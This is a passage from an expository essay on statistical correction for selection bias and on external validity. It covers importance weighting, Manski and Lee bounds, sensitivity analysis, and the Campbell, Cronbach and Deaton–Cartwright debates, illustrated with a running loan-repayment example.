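As a compromise for samples of moderate size, Shimodaira proposed raising each weight to a power between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting), and choosing the power by an estimate of the prediction error. Shimodaira's result for correct models compared only different weightings. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024) strengthened it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They proved that, for a broad class of correct models with a fixed number of parameters, no method of any kind beats unweighted maximum likelihood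 by more than a constant factor in the worst case, once the sample is large enough.

Ge and colleagues suggest that large modern models are flexible enough to count as approximately correct. This is plausible, but such models may still need weights. As Ge and colleagues acknowledge, others have proved that unweighted fitting can be suboptimal for some very flexible models whose number of parameters is not fixed.

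### An error that leaves no trace

A lender that divides each repaid loan by the approval rate for its group gets these estimates of how many of its 1,000 applicants would repay:

Case A: 360/0.9 + 60/0.3 = 400 + 200 = 600

Case B: 360/0.9 + 90/0.3 = 400 + 300 = 700

The weights recover the true 60% in case A. In case B they move the estimate from 75% to 70%, which is still 10 points too high. The lender could not detect this error from its data, because the approval rates are correct and the weighted loan book contains salaried and self-employed people in the right proportions. The lender could rule out missing completely at random, because the approval rates for the two groups differ, but it could not tell whether the data are missing at random or missing not at random.

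The usual advice is to record more variables and ask people who know the selection process whether anything important is still missing. This works well when somebody has documented the process, but much less well when people select themselves for reasons they never write down. A lender could find out whether an important variable is missing by granting some loans at random, as Monedo did.

Another reply is sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst calculates how wrong the answer would be if omitted variables had a given strength. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, did this for OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1. They used its performance on competition mathematics problems (the source), which it had probably seen in training, to estimate its performance on altered versions of the same problems (the targets). The estimates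 were adjusted for features of the text but were still too optimistic, especially where the alterations changed the logic of a problem and not just its surface.

The size of the possible bias depends on how strongly the omitted variables predict the outcome, how strongly they predict the weights, and how closely these two influences are related. The data do not determine any of these, so the analyst must supply them, perhaps by checking how much the estimate changes when a known variable is left out. For GPT-4.1, Lin and colleagues increased the assumed strength until their bound reached the model's true performance. This shows that omitted variables could account for the gap, but not that anyone could have chosen the right strength in advance. When they trained other models to guard against omitted variables, performance peaked when the combined strength of those variables was set to about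 0.8 for judging emotion in sentences and 0.06 for detecting hate speech.

### Few cases with large weights

Recording more variables makes ignorability easier to believe, but it tends to make overlap worse. The lender's data in case B would look the same if the officer had approved every self-employed applicant who made a good impression and none who made a poor one. Recording the impression would then make selection ignorable, but the lender would have no loans to self-employed people who made a poor impression. Weighting cannot correct for their absence, so the lender could only extrapolate from other applicants.

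Near failures of overlap are more common. If the lender approves 10% of the 300 applicants who made a poor impression, each of those 30 loans gets a weight of 10. By a rule of thumb from survey statistics, (Σw)²/Σw², the lender's 600 weighted loans are about as informative as 257 unweighted ones, compared with 450 in case A. If the approval rate were 1%, three loans would represent all 300 applicants, and one default among them would lower the estimate for all 1,000 applicants by 10 percentage points.

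Lam, Li and Prusty (2020) stress in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift* that this problem remains even when the weights are known exactly. Estimating the weights adds further error, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much of the existing theory assumes the weights are either bounded or known.

Most remedies reduce variance but add some bias. Shimodaira's flattened weights do this, as do relative weights, which divide the target density by a mixture of the target and source densities. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses relative weights because ordinary weights can grow without limit where source data are scarce. With an equal mixture, no relative weight can exceed 2, and the weight of 9 in the servicing example becomes 1.8.

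Lam and colleagues instead combine the weights with a regression. They predict the outcome for every case in the target, then use the weighted source data only to correct the prediction errors. These errors are usually smaller than the outcomes, so large weights distort the estimate less. The method resembles the doubly robust estimators of causal inference, which give the right answer in large samples if either the regression or the weights are correct. If selection depends on something unrecorded, neither helps, because both the regression and the weights are biased.

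The analyst can also leave out variables that are unrelated to the outcome. If a lender's new applicants use different phones from its old ones, weighting by phone makes the estimate less precise without correcting anything. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) train a network to compress the inputs into a few features that predict the outcome, then compute weights from those features alone. This method had the highest average accuracy of four variants on six datasets. But the compression can lose information that matters, and source and target may then appear to overlap well only because the features miss the difference between them. In the study of GPT-4.1, several simpler language models detected almost no difference between the original problems and those with altered logic.

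### Weighting in large neural networks

A large neural network can often fit every training example perfectly, which leaves no errors for importance weights to trade off. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the networks predicted the heavier class more often. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. On average, 82% of the models trained with different weights agreed about a test image, similar to the 78% agreement among networks that differed only in their random starting points. A language model trained to recognize paraphrases behaved similarly.

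Theory for simpler networks suggests why the weights lose influence. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, training moves it towards the position farthest from the nearest examples on either side. That position depends on where those examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan later gave a formal account of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). Byrd and Lipton found that penalizing large parameters restored some of the weights' influence. But the amount of correction then depends on the size of the penalty, and it is unclear how to choose that size.

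Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied early training on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network separated the common digits from each other by step 40 and the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both versions eventually reach the same solution, so weights help only if training stops early.

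These experiments weighted examples by class rather than by input, so they are relevant to covariate shift only because both kinds of weighting work through the same mechanism. Vo (2025) tried to test covariate shift directly in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, but every version of the network stayed near 50% accuracy on a binary classification task, so we can learn little about weighting from the results.

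Methods that update the weights during training have produced more encouraging evidence. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, pointed out that good weights for complex data such as images require features from a trained network, but training that network properly requires the weights. They therefore alternated between estimating the weights and training the network in every small batch of data, and the method compared well with its rivals on three image datasets. Unlike the classical approach, it uses a small set of labelled examples from the target. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, report that the approach performs strongly on large modern datasets, and they reduce the considerable computation it requires.

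Weights can keep their influence in language models, because developers usually train on most of the text only once or a few times and the model does not fit all of it perfectly. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) calls the weighting of domains, such as code or web pages, critically important in training. But developers often choose these weights by experimenting with small models rather than by computing the ratio of target to source. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) used such ratios to reweight training tasks for models that learn from examples in their input. The gains were small under large shifts and negligible otherwise.

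Although weights can lose their effect during training, they remain useful for testing. However closely a finished network fits its training data, developers can weight held-back examples to estimate its error in the target population, provided that selection is ignorable and overlap holds. In practice, these estimates can mislead. Kimura and Hino cite experiments by Wouter Kouw and Marco Loog in which weighted estimates were consistently below the true error.

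## Bounding the answer when selection is unknown

Heckman's correction and importance weighting both give the lender a single repayment rate, and both depend on an assumption about rejected applicants that the lender cannot check from the loan book. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, recommended starting without any such assumption. The analyst first finds every value consistent with the data, then adds assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows the range. A reader who doubts an assumption can use the wider range found without it.

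### The worst-case range

The average outcome among cases with recorded traits x combines the observed and the missing cases:

E(y|x) = E(y|x, S=1) · P(S=1|x) + E(y|x, S=0) · P(S=0|x)

With unlimited data, the analyst would know every term except E(y|x, S=0), the average among the missing cases. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, whose journal version came out in 1989, pointed out that if no outcome can fall below K₀ or rise above K₁, this average cannot do so either. Replacing it with K₀ gives the lowest possible value of E(y|x), and replacing it with K₁ gives the highest. The two differ by

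(K₁ − K₀) · P(S=0|x)

so the width of the range is the share of cases missing times the range of the outcome itself.

Repayment is either 0 or 1 and the lender rejected 40% of its applicants, so the range of possible repayment rates is 40 percentage points wide. In case A, 420 of the 1,000 applicants received a loan and repaid it. The rate among all applicants is therefore 42% if every rejected applicant would have defaulted and 82% if every one would have repaid. In case B, 450 approved applicants repaid, which gives a range of 45% to 85%. Both ranges contain the true 60%, and the lender does not need to know which case it is in. Approving a larger share of applicants would narrow both ranges.

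Manski's example was a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men in December 1985. Six months later they could find only 64 of them, and 21 of those had a home. The share of all the men who had a home was therefore between 20% (21/106) and 59% (63/106), depending on how many of the 42 missing men had one. For women the range was 10% to 65%, because the interviewers lost track of more than half of them. The range for the difference between the sexes is as wide as these two ranges combined, so the women's rate could have been anything from 50 percentage points below the men's to 45 points above it.

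If the outcome has no known limits, the worst-case range for its average is infinite. Manski suspected that economists had overlooked the bound partly because so many studied average log wages, which have no obvious upper limit. The median can still be bounded, but only when more than half of the outcomes are observed. In Britain in 2000, 83% of men aged 22 to 59 had jobs. If the others would all have earned less than any worker, the median for all men is at the 40th percentile of workers' wages. If they would all have earned more, it is at the 60th.

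### Treatment effects and zero

Suppose the lender sends payment reminders to 40% of its borrowers, mainly the ones its staff worry about, and 70% of those reminded repay. Of the 60% who get no reminder, 80% repay. If everyone got a reminder, the repayment rate would be between 28% (0.4 × 0.7) and 88%. If nobody did, it would be between 48% and 88%. The average effect of a reminder is therefore between −60 points (28 − 88) and +40 points (88 − 48).

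Without any data, the effect could be anywhere from −100 to +100 points. Manski showed that the data always cut this range in half and that the remaining half always contains zero. It contains zero because one of each borrower's two potential outcomes is missing, and the missing outcome could be the same as the observed one for every borrower. In that case, the reminders had no effect. Without assumptions, an analyst can rule out very large effects but can never establish whether a treatment helps or harms.

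### Assumptions that narrow the range

Analysts are often more confident about the direction of selection than about its strength. The lender might assume that, within each employment group, rejected applicants would repay no more often than approved ones. The observed repayment rates are then upper limits for the rejected applicants, and the range narrows to 42–60% in case A and 45–70% in case B. In case A the true rate is at the upper end, because approval within each group was unrelated to repayment.

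The same kind of assumption narrows the range for the reminders. If the borrowers who worry the staff would repay no more often than the others under equal treatment, the lowest possible effect rises from −60 points to −10. If the lender also assumes that a reminder never causes anyone to default, the range becomes 0 to +40, but this assumes away the question of whether reminders do harm. Manski suggested that such an assumption might be reasonable for the effect of chemotherapy on cancer patients' survival time, but this seems a poor example because chemotherapy sometimes kills.

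An instrument, the kind of excluded variable that Heckman's method uses, can also narrow the range. Suppose the lender in case B randomly assigns applications to two officers who offer identical terms.

| | Lenient officer | Strict officer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 500 | 500 |
| Approved | 375 | 225 |
| Approved and repaid | 275 | 175 |
| Worst-case range | 55% to 80% | 35% to 90% |

Random assignment makes the true rate the same for both officers' applicants, apart from chance, so it must lie in both ranges. Here the overlap is the lenient officer's range. A third officer who approved everyone would reveal the exact rate.

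Heckman's model can use an instrument to get a single value because it also assumes how unrecorded causes affect selection and the outcome. In *Instrumental Variables, Selection Models, and Tight Bounds on the Average Treatment Effect*, Heckman and Edward Vytlacil note that a selection model needs stronger conditions than Manski's use of instruments, even when it doesn't assume particular distributions.

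### Trimming and the Job Corps

A randomized experiment can still have missing outcomes. The Job Corps is a US government programme that gives disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24 about eight months of residential training. In the mid-1990s, evaluators randomly decided which eligible applicants could enrol. Randomization gave a sound estimate of the effect on earnings, but it did not show whether the training raised hourly wages or just helped people find work, because only people with jobs have wages and the programme affected who had a job.

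In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2008; journal version 2009), Lee first compared employment rates. Four years after assignment (week 208), about 61% of the programme group and 57% of the control group had jobs. Lee then assumed monotonicity, that is, that the programme kept nobody out of work who would otherwise have had a job. If so, everyone employed in the control group would have had a job in either group. The programme group's workers included these always-employed people and others who had jobs only because of the programme. Since assignment was random, the always-employed make up the same share of both groups, so the extra workers must be about 6.8% of the programme group's workers.

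Nobody can tell which workers these are, but at the extremes they are either the lowest-paid 6.8% or the highest-paid 6.8%. Removing the lowest-paid gives the highest possible average wage for the always-employed members of the programme group, and removing the highest-paid gives the lowest. Subtracting the control group's average wage from each figure gives the bounds on the programme's effect on the wages of the always-employed.

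The resulting range was −0.019 to 0.093 log points, or roughly −2% to +10%. The worst-case range for the effect on everyone was −0.75 to 0.80 log points, or roughly −53% to +123%. The true worst-case range would be even wider, because Lee limited missing wages to between $2.46 and $15.96 an hour, the averages of the lowest and highest twentieths of observed wages.

Lee argued that the range, which includes zero, should be compared with about −0.058 log points rather than with zero. Trainees lose work experience, so their wages should have been lower by about that amount if the training had taught them nothing. Trimming separately within five groups defined by predicted wages narrowed the bounds slightly, to −0.012 and 0.089, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.112. This interval excludes −0.058, which suggests that the training raised wages, provided that Lee's estimate of the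 wage loss from missed experience is about right.

The width of these bounds depends on the difference between the two groups' employment rates, not on the share of wages missing. In week 90 the employment rates were almost equal, and the bounds were 0.042 and 0.043 although 54% of wages were missing. This precision comes largely from the monotonicity assumption. If the programme had moved some people into work and an equal number out of work and into further education, the rates would also have been equal, but the workers in the two groups would not have been comparable. Lee found no significant differences between the recorded traits of the workers in the two groups.

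*Better Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) shows that monotonicity fails for the Job Corps. Its method allows for the programme raising employment among some kinds of people and lowering it among others, as long as the direction is the same for everyone with the same recorded traits. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020), another version of this work, reports that the method narrows the bounds on the wage effect almost to a single value.

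### Wages in Britain

In *Changes in the Distribution of Male and Female Wages Accounting for Employment*, Blundell, Gosling and colleagues (2007) asked whether the rise in British wage inequality was real or only reflected changes in who worked. Male employment had fallen from 93% in 1978 to 83% in 2000. Worst-case bounds were informative for some questions, but not for changes in the pay gaps between men and women or between education groups. Such a change involves four medians, one for each group in each of two years, and the uncertainty about each median widens the bounds.

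In the working-paper version, Blundell, Gosling and colleagues (2004) describe how they narrowed the bounds. They first tried using the benefits a person could claim when out of work as an instrument. For men, this put the lower bound above the upper bound, which is impossible if the instrument is valid. They replaced it with the weaker assumption that people entitled to higher benefits tend to have potential wages at least as high as those of people entitled to less. This is plausible because benefits covered housing costs, and people with better housing probably earn more. The data for men were consistent with this assumption. For women, the worst-case bounds were so wide that the researchers could not reject any of the assumptions, so the women's data provide little evidence for them.

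They also assumed that the median wage nonworkers could earn was no higher than the median among workers with the same recorded traits. They supported this by showing that people who had spells out of work earned less when employed than people who always worked. But this comparison leaves out those who never worked, about 6% of men and 11% of women. And Mulligan and Rubinstein found the opposite kind of selection among American women in the 1970s.

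With these assumptions, the working paper reports that wages at the 75th percentile grew by at least 25 percentage points more than wages at the 25th. The wages of young, less educated women grew by at least 24 points more than those of similar men. That minimum is larger than the gain in observed wages, so selection had hidden some of these women's progress. Mulligan and Rubinstein concluded that selection had exaggerated women's progress in the United States. The studies cover different countries and groups, so both could be right.

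### Limiting how far selection departs from ignorability

Sensitivity models, such as the one Lin and colleagues applied to GPT-4.1, limit how far selection may depart from ignorability. This gives results between the single answer implied by ignorability and the worst-case range. Masten, Poirier and Zhang (2024) set the limit with one number, c, when bounding treatment effects. As c grows, their bounds widen until they reach the no-assumption bounds.

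Two papers from 2026 apply the idea to generalizing randomized trials. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (Asiaee, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compares people in the trial and the target who have the same recorded traits and treatment. It assumes that no outcome is more than Λ times, or less than 1/Λ times, as likely in the target as in the trial. Setting Λ = 1 gives the usual assumption that recorded traits explain all the relevant differences, and letting Λ grow without limit leads back to the worst case.

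The lender can use the same limit by treating its approved applicants as the source and its rejected applicants as the target. In case B, this gives the following ranges for the repayment rate among all applicants:

| Λ | Possible repayment rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 1.5 | 62.5% to 75% |
| 2 | 58.5% to 77.5% |
| No limit | 45% to 85% |

The true value, 60%, lies outside the range for Λ = 1.5. Among self-employed applicants, 60% of those approved repaid but only 31% of those rejected would have, so the correct Λ is about 1.9, which the lender could not learn from its data.

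For outcomes that take many values, Asiaee and colleagues proved that the extreme cases have a simple form. With Λ = 2, the highest possible average comes from doubling the weight of the top third of outcomes and halving the weight of the rest. The bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower range follows from the same assumptions and data. To avoid choosing Λ, an analyst can report the smallest value at which the range for the treatment effect includes zero, but someone still has to judge whether a shift of that size is likely. Paul Rosenbaum had proposed a similar measure for studies without random assignment.

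Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, consider the cause of the shift instead. If an unrecorded trait changes the treatment effect by the same amount per unit for everyone, then

error = (how much the trait changes the effect) × (how much its average differs between trial and target)

where the comparison of averages allows for recorded traits. Suppose a trial puts the effect of reminders at 6 points after adjustment, but reminders help people with irregular incomes by up to 8 points more than others. If the share of such people differs by at most 25 points between trial and target, the error is at most 2 points, and the effect in the target lies between 4 and 8.

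Most lenders could discuss these two quantities more easily than a value of Λ. The paper also expresses them without units, so an analyst can ask what would happen if the missing trait mattered as much as, say, age. That comparison is helpful, though researchers may have failed to record a trait because it is unlike the ones they recorded. The formula also requires the effect to change linearly with the trait, which the distributional bounds do not.

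### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

Many researchers find worst-case bounds too wide to guide a decision. Lee objected that the worst-case range for the Job Corps was almost as consistent with large losses as with large gains, and that it included effects few people would find plausible. Labour economists know a lot about how training affects wages, and ignoring that knowledge seems wasteful. An official deciding whether to fund a programme also gets little help from a range that must contain zero.

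Manski replies that a wide range correctly describes how little the data establish, and that any narrower answer gets its precision from assumptions. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* he argued that journals and the public reward strong conclusions, which tempts researchers to make assumptions "far stronger than they can persuasively defend". Researchers with the same data but different assumptions then reach opposite conclusions, and no further analysis of those data can resolve the disagreement. The competing estimates of the American gender wage gap are a fairly good example.

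The reply is a convincing reason to report the worst-case range first, since doing so takes almost no effort, but a less convincing reason to stop there, which Manski did not recommend. Lee's bounds and those in the British study became informative through assumptions that readers can examine individually. In the British study, the bounds also showed that an instrument was bad.

Whether a range is too wide also depends on the decision. If the lender in case B needs 90% of borrowers to repay, a range of 45% to 85% shows that it should not lend to everyone. If the lender needs only 75%, it must either defend a further assumption or grant some loans at random.

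## Internal and external validity in research design

Granting some loans at random would show the lender how this year's applicants repay, but not how people would repay at a new branch in another country, with other loan officers and other courts. Weighting can't correct for this difference, because everyone in the lender's data lives under the same courts. Education researchers face the same problem when a school asks whether an experiment done elsewhere applies to its own pupils. Researchers in the tradition that Donald Campbell began treat the answer as a judgement that good design and repeated studies can support but a formula can't settle.

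### Twelve threats to validity

*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963) expanded a 1957 article by Campbell into a guide for education researchers. It listed 12 threats to validity, meaning ways a conclusion from an experiment can go wrong.

Eight of these concern internal validity. One is history, an outside event that coincides with the treatment. In a 1940 study of attitudes, France fell while the students were reading Nazi propaganda. Another is statistical regression. Suppose scores on a test average 10 and the correlation between two sittings is 0.5. Pupils who get remedial teaching because they scored 7 will average about 8.5 the next time, even if the teaching is useless. The other six are maturation (pupils get older or more tired), practice from taking a test twice, changes in the instrument or the graders, initial differences between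 the groups, unequal dropout, and groups that mature at different rates. Random assignment to treatment and control groups deals with most of these, because outside events and time affect both groups alike.

It does not address the four threats to external validity. Two of them come from the study's own procedures. A pretest may change how people respond to the treatment, and people who receive several treatments may still be reacting to an earlier one. In the published evidence, pretests either had no effect or made people less responsive, as when a pretest made spelling lessons less effective. This surprised those who had expected pretests to make people more responsive.

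The third threat is the interaction of selection and treatment. Campbell and Stanley imagine a researcher whom nine school systems turn down before a tenth agrees to take part. The tenth probably has higher morale and less fear of inspection than the others. The estimated effect is still correct if these differences raise scores equally with and without the treatment. Suppose a new teaching method raises the average score in ordinary schools from 50 to 60. If it raises scores in the tenth system from 55 to 65, the experiment finds the correct effect of 10 points. If teachers there also use the new method more effectively, so that scores rise from 55 to 75, the experiment finds an effect of 20 points. Campbell and Stanley therefore wanted researchers to report how many schools had refused, and to study a few pupils in many schools instead of many pupils in a few.

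Reactive arrangements are the remaining threat. People who know they are in an experiment may play a part or try to guess what the experimenter wants. In one study the researcher sent a random half of each class to a separate room with unfamiliar teachers, which must have made the pupils wonder what was going on. Campbell and Stanley cite a 1958 study by Ellis Page as a model of how to avoid this. In that study, 74 teachers in 12 school systems rolled a marked die to decide which pupils would get written comments on an ordinary test, and the next ordinary test measured the effect. As far as anyone could tell, none of the 2,139 pupils knew about the experiment. The comments improved results, with little sign that the effect varied by grade, subject or ability.

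### Why there is no formula

Campbell and Stanley traced the difficulty of establishing external validity to David Hume's argument that logic never fully justifies generalizing from experience. Strictly, an experiment demonstrates an effect only under the conditions its groups shared, including the pupils' age and region, the air pressure, and the position of the stars. Researchers ignore the position of the stars because they guess that it makes no difference.

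Campbell and Stanley described their threats to external validity as guesses about which factors change a treatment's effect. These guesses come from experience in each field. Nobody has found that weighing an iron bar changes how it behaves later, but its orientation in a magnetic field might matter a great deal. Measuring schoolchildren might change their later behavior a great deal, while their orientation in a magnetic field has no known effect.

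This seems to be the strongest point in the tradition's favour. Generalizing by importance weighting still requires somebody to choose the variables that go into the weights, and that choice is a guess about what changes the outcome or the effect. Pearl and Bareinboim later complained, fairly, that this literature lists threats without giving the conditions under which a result can be carried over, though their own method also starts from assumptions about which mechanisms differ between populations.

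Campbell and Stanley also assumed that the closer two events are in time, space and measured characteristics, the more they tend to follow the same laws. They called this the "stickiness" of nature. They concluded that an experiment should resemble the conditions in which its results will be applied as closely as internal validity allows, but acknowledged that physics and chemistry had advanced without any attention to representativeness.

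### Four validities and five principles

In 1979 Thomas Cook and Campbell divided internal and external validity into four kinds. They separated statistical conclusion validity (whether treatment and outcome are related beyond chance) from internal validity (whether the relation is causal). They also separated construct validity (whether researchers have labelled the cause and the effect correctly) from external validity, which now covered generalization across people and settings.

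Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference between construct and external validity with a study in Montreal. Nurses at one hospital gave patients a tour and basic facts about surgery before their operations. Construct validity concerns whether "patient education" is the right name for this treatment. If only the facts helped and the tour did nothing, "information" would be better. External validity concerns whether the same programme would work in other hospitals. Shadish and colleagues also moved the boundary between the two, so that construct validity includes the labelling of people and settings. They describe themselves as "modestly dismayed" by the number of meanings these terms have acquired, several of which they introduced themselves.

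Random sampling would justify generalizing to a known population, and Shadish and colleagues recommend it wherever it is feasible. But few experiments sample people at random, and hardly any sample treatments, outcomes or settings that way. Scientists generalize anyway, using five principles that Shadish and colleagues identified. Suppose the lender has found that text reminders raise repayment in one city and is considering them for another.

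- Surface similarity: the researcher compares the obvious features of the study and the target. Borrowers in both cities have phones and pay monthly.
- Ruling out irrelevancies: some differences do not change the effect. If reminders worked equally well on every brand of phone, the lender can ignore the fact that people in the second city own different ones.
- Making discriminations: other differences limit the effect. A reminder may help people who forget to pay but not people who have no money.
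- Interpolation and extrapolation: if reminders sent two days and six days ahead both work, four days will probably work too. Thirty days is a riskier guess.
- Causal explanation: if the lender establishes that reminders work by jogging people's memory, it can predict that they will do little where banks collect payments automatically.

Shadish and colleagues think most experimental work still relies on surface similarity, which they consider the weakest of these. Their account of the cancer drug Endostatin shows how it can fail. In the 1990s Judah Folkman's laboratory in Boston reported that the drug shrank tumours. Other respected researchers couldn't reproduce the result, even with samples his laboratory had sent them. They succeeded only after going to Boston to learn how to make, store and handle the drug, and at what depth and angle to inject it.

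The principles are useful as a checklist, but they include no guidance on how to weight them or resolve conflicts between them. Shadish and colleagues themselves called the theory incomplete.

### Cronbach's objection

Lee Cronbach, a psychologist known for work on mental tests, thought Campbell had concentrated on the wrong question. A finding about one past study in one place is of little interest in itself, because people who use research want to know about the cases they have to deal with. Parents choosing between a private and a public school, for example, care about how their own child would do at each, not about the average difference between their pupils.

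In a 1982 book on evaluating social programmes, Cronbach described a study by its units, treatments, observations and settings. Lowercase utos stands for the instances in the study, such as the borrowers the lender texted, the messages it sent, the repayments it recorded, and the branch and year. Uppercase UTOS is the domain the study's question is about, perhaps all the lender's borrowers in that city and any polite reminder. *UTOS stands for units, treatments, observations and settings that the study did not cover, such as rejected applicants, phone calls instead of texts, or a recession.

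People making decisions are usually most concerned with what Cronbach called *UTOS, the units, treatments, observations and settings that differ from those studied. For example, after an experiment in Tennessee found benefits from smaller classes, Tennessee and California reduced class sizes statewide, which required many new teachers and classrooms. Shadish and colleagues note that some of the teachers may have been less qualified than those in the experiment, and that more pupils had lessons in trailers. Although the policy had the same name as the experimental treatment, both the treatment and the setting were different. Cronbach also pointed out that most doubts about generalization come up after a study is over, when its designers can no longer choose a more suitable sample.

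The dispute was partly about terminology. Cronbach used "internal validity" for the step from utos to UTOS, and "external validity" for extrapolation to cases nobody had studied. Whether a result from sampled schools holds for all schools of that type is a question of internal validity for Cronbach and of external validity for Campbell. The substantive disagreement was about how to spend a limited budget. Cronbach would accept more uncertainty about cause and effect in exchange for a wider range of people and settings, or for quicker answers for the people running a programme.

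Campbell's side conceded a good deal. In the 1980s Campbell proposed renaming internal validity "local molar causal validity". "Local" means that the conclusion covers only the study's own conditions, and "molar" means that it concerns the treatment as a whole package. Shadish and colleagues adopted Cronbach's four elements and modelled their two kinds of generalization on UTOS and *UTOS. They also called it foolhardy to recommend experiments routinely as a gold standard. However, they still treated internal validity as a separate question and the randomized experiment as the best way to answer it.

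### The dispute among economists

Economists had a similar argument about foreign aid. In 2010 Angus Deaton argued that randomized experiments have no special ability to produce credible knowledge, and that trials that test only whether a project works, and not why, would do little for the understanding of economic development. Guido Imbens replied the same year in *Better LATE than Nothing*. (LATE is the local average treatment effect, the average effect on the people whom an instrument induces to take a treatment.) Imbens argued that the turn to experiments and natural experiments had made estimates more credible and clarified which population each estimate describes.

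The fullest statement of the critics' case is by Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*. They write the outcome for person i as

Yᵢ = θ(wᵢ) · Tᵢ + (the contribution of other causes)

where T is 1 for treated people and 0 for others, and w stands for support factors, the conditions a treatment needs in order to work. A television left on can burn down a house, but only with faulty wiring and something nearby that will catch fire. The average treatment effect is the average of θ(w), so two populations have the same average effect only if their support factors have the same net effect on average.

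In the lending example, suppose the support factor for reminders is being forgetful, meaning that a person has the money but loses track of the date. Reminders raise repayment by 20 points among forgetful people and have no effect on anyone else. If 10% of salaried and 50% of self-employed applicants are forgetful, the formula gives the earlier effects of 2 and 10 points. It also gives 4 points for the approved borrowers of case A, 20% of whom are forgetful, and 6 points for all applicants, 30% of whom are forgetful.

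The lender could adjust its estimate from 4 to 6 points by weighting on employment. If it then opened in a country with the same mix of jobs, but where banks collect loan payments automatically, this weighting would still predict 6 points, while the true effect would be close to zero. Deaton and Cartwright conclude that reweighting requires the right support factors to be recorded in both places and the same equation to hold in both. A trial cannot establish either condition. Randomization lets researchers estimate an effect without knowing the causal structure, but they need that knowledge to use the result elsewhere.

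Repeating a trial may not show whether its result will hold in new circumstances. Deaton and Cartwright illustrate this with Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that expects food whenever the farmer appears, because he has fed it every morning. On Christmas morning, he wrings its neck. A randomized trial on all the earlier mornings would have supported the chicken's theory, but the chicken did not understand why farmers feed chickens.

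In practice, critics mainly object to direct comparisons of results from different countries. The Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a research network that runs trials around the world, ranked programmes by the extra years of schooling they produced for each $100. Deworming in Kenya produced 11.91 years, secondary scholarships in Ghana 0.17, and conditional cash transfers in Mexico 0.01. A donor could reasonably conclude from this ranking that deworming in Kenya was a good use of money, but not that deworming would do better than scholarships in Ghana. Cash transfers have raised school attendance in many countries, but they cannot do so where there are no schools.

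Deaton and Cartwright also think it is unhelpful to demand "external validity" of a trial. A result that holds nowhere else can still refute a theory, show that a treatment can work, or show a donor whether its own project succeeded.

Their case against simple extrapolation is convincing, but it doesn't favor other methods because, as they acknowledge, results from observational studies also depend on support factors. Their remedy, finding out why a treatment works, resembles Shadish and colleagues' principle of causal explanation. In *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, Deaton later wrote that supporters and critics of trials had learned from one another to some extent.

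### Making the judgement systematic

*Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) restates much of this in terms of potential outcomes. It distinguishes four dimensions close to Cronbach's: X-validity for populations, T-validity for treatments, Y-validity for outcomes and C-validity for contexts.

An analyst who wants to estimate the size of an effect in a target population can use weighting, regression or both. Applying that estimate to a new context requires assuming that the recorded variables capture everything about the context that changes the effect. That assumption fails when banks collect payments automatically.

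Researchers often need to know only the sign of the effect in the target, which requires weaker assumptions than estimating its size. To infer the sign, they deliberately include varied populations, treatments, outcomes or contexts, and assume that the effect in the target lies between the smallest and largest effects among them. If all of those effects are positive, the effect in the target must be positive too.

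Researchers can then test how many of the variations support the claim. Suppose experiments on four separate groups give one-sided p-values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20. If no more than two of the effects were positive, at least two of these results would be due to chance. Combining the two weakest results with Fisher's method gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is fairly good evidence that at least three of the effects are positive. The evidence that all four are positive is only as strong as the weakest result, which has a p-value of 0.20.

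This improves on a paragraph of caveats because readers can see which variations the researcher tried and the result of each. It formalizes the older advice to demonstrate an effect under a wide variety of conditions. Researchers must still judge whether the target lies within the range, because the data cannot show this. For example, four groups of borrowers who all pay by hand would not cover a country with automatic payment.

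Trying many conditions also has a drawback. *Sign congruence, external validity, and replication* (2024) shows that researchers generally cannot learn about external validity by repeating a study unless the two studies have essentially the same design. If the second study takes place in another city and also measures repayment differently, a different result could come from either change, and a matching result could mean that the two changes cancelled out. This is a serious problem for the Campbell tradition, which relies heavily on replication. *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation* (Slough and Tyson, 2024) therefore bases the accumulation of evidence on shared causal mechanisms.

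### Whether internal validity comes first

Campbell and Stanley called internal validity the "sine qua non" and thought an experiment could not be interpreted without it. They also valued external validity, and noted that features which strengthen one often weaken the other. Shadish and colleagues did not think internal validity should routinely take priority, but they argued that research programmes that neglected it had tended to produce few clear answers. For example, researchers still disagreed about whether school vouchers worked decades after they were first proposed.

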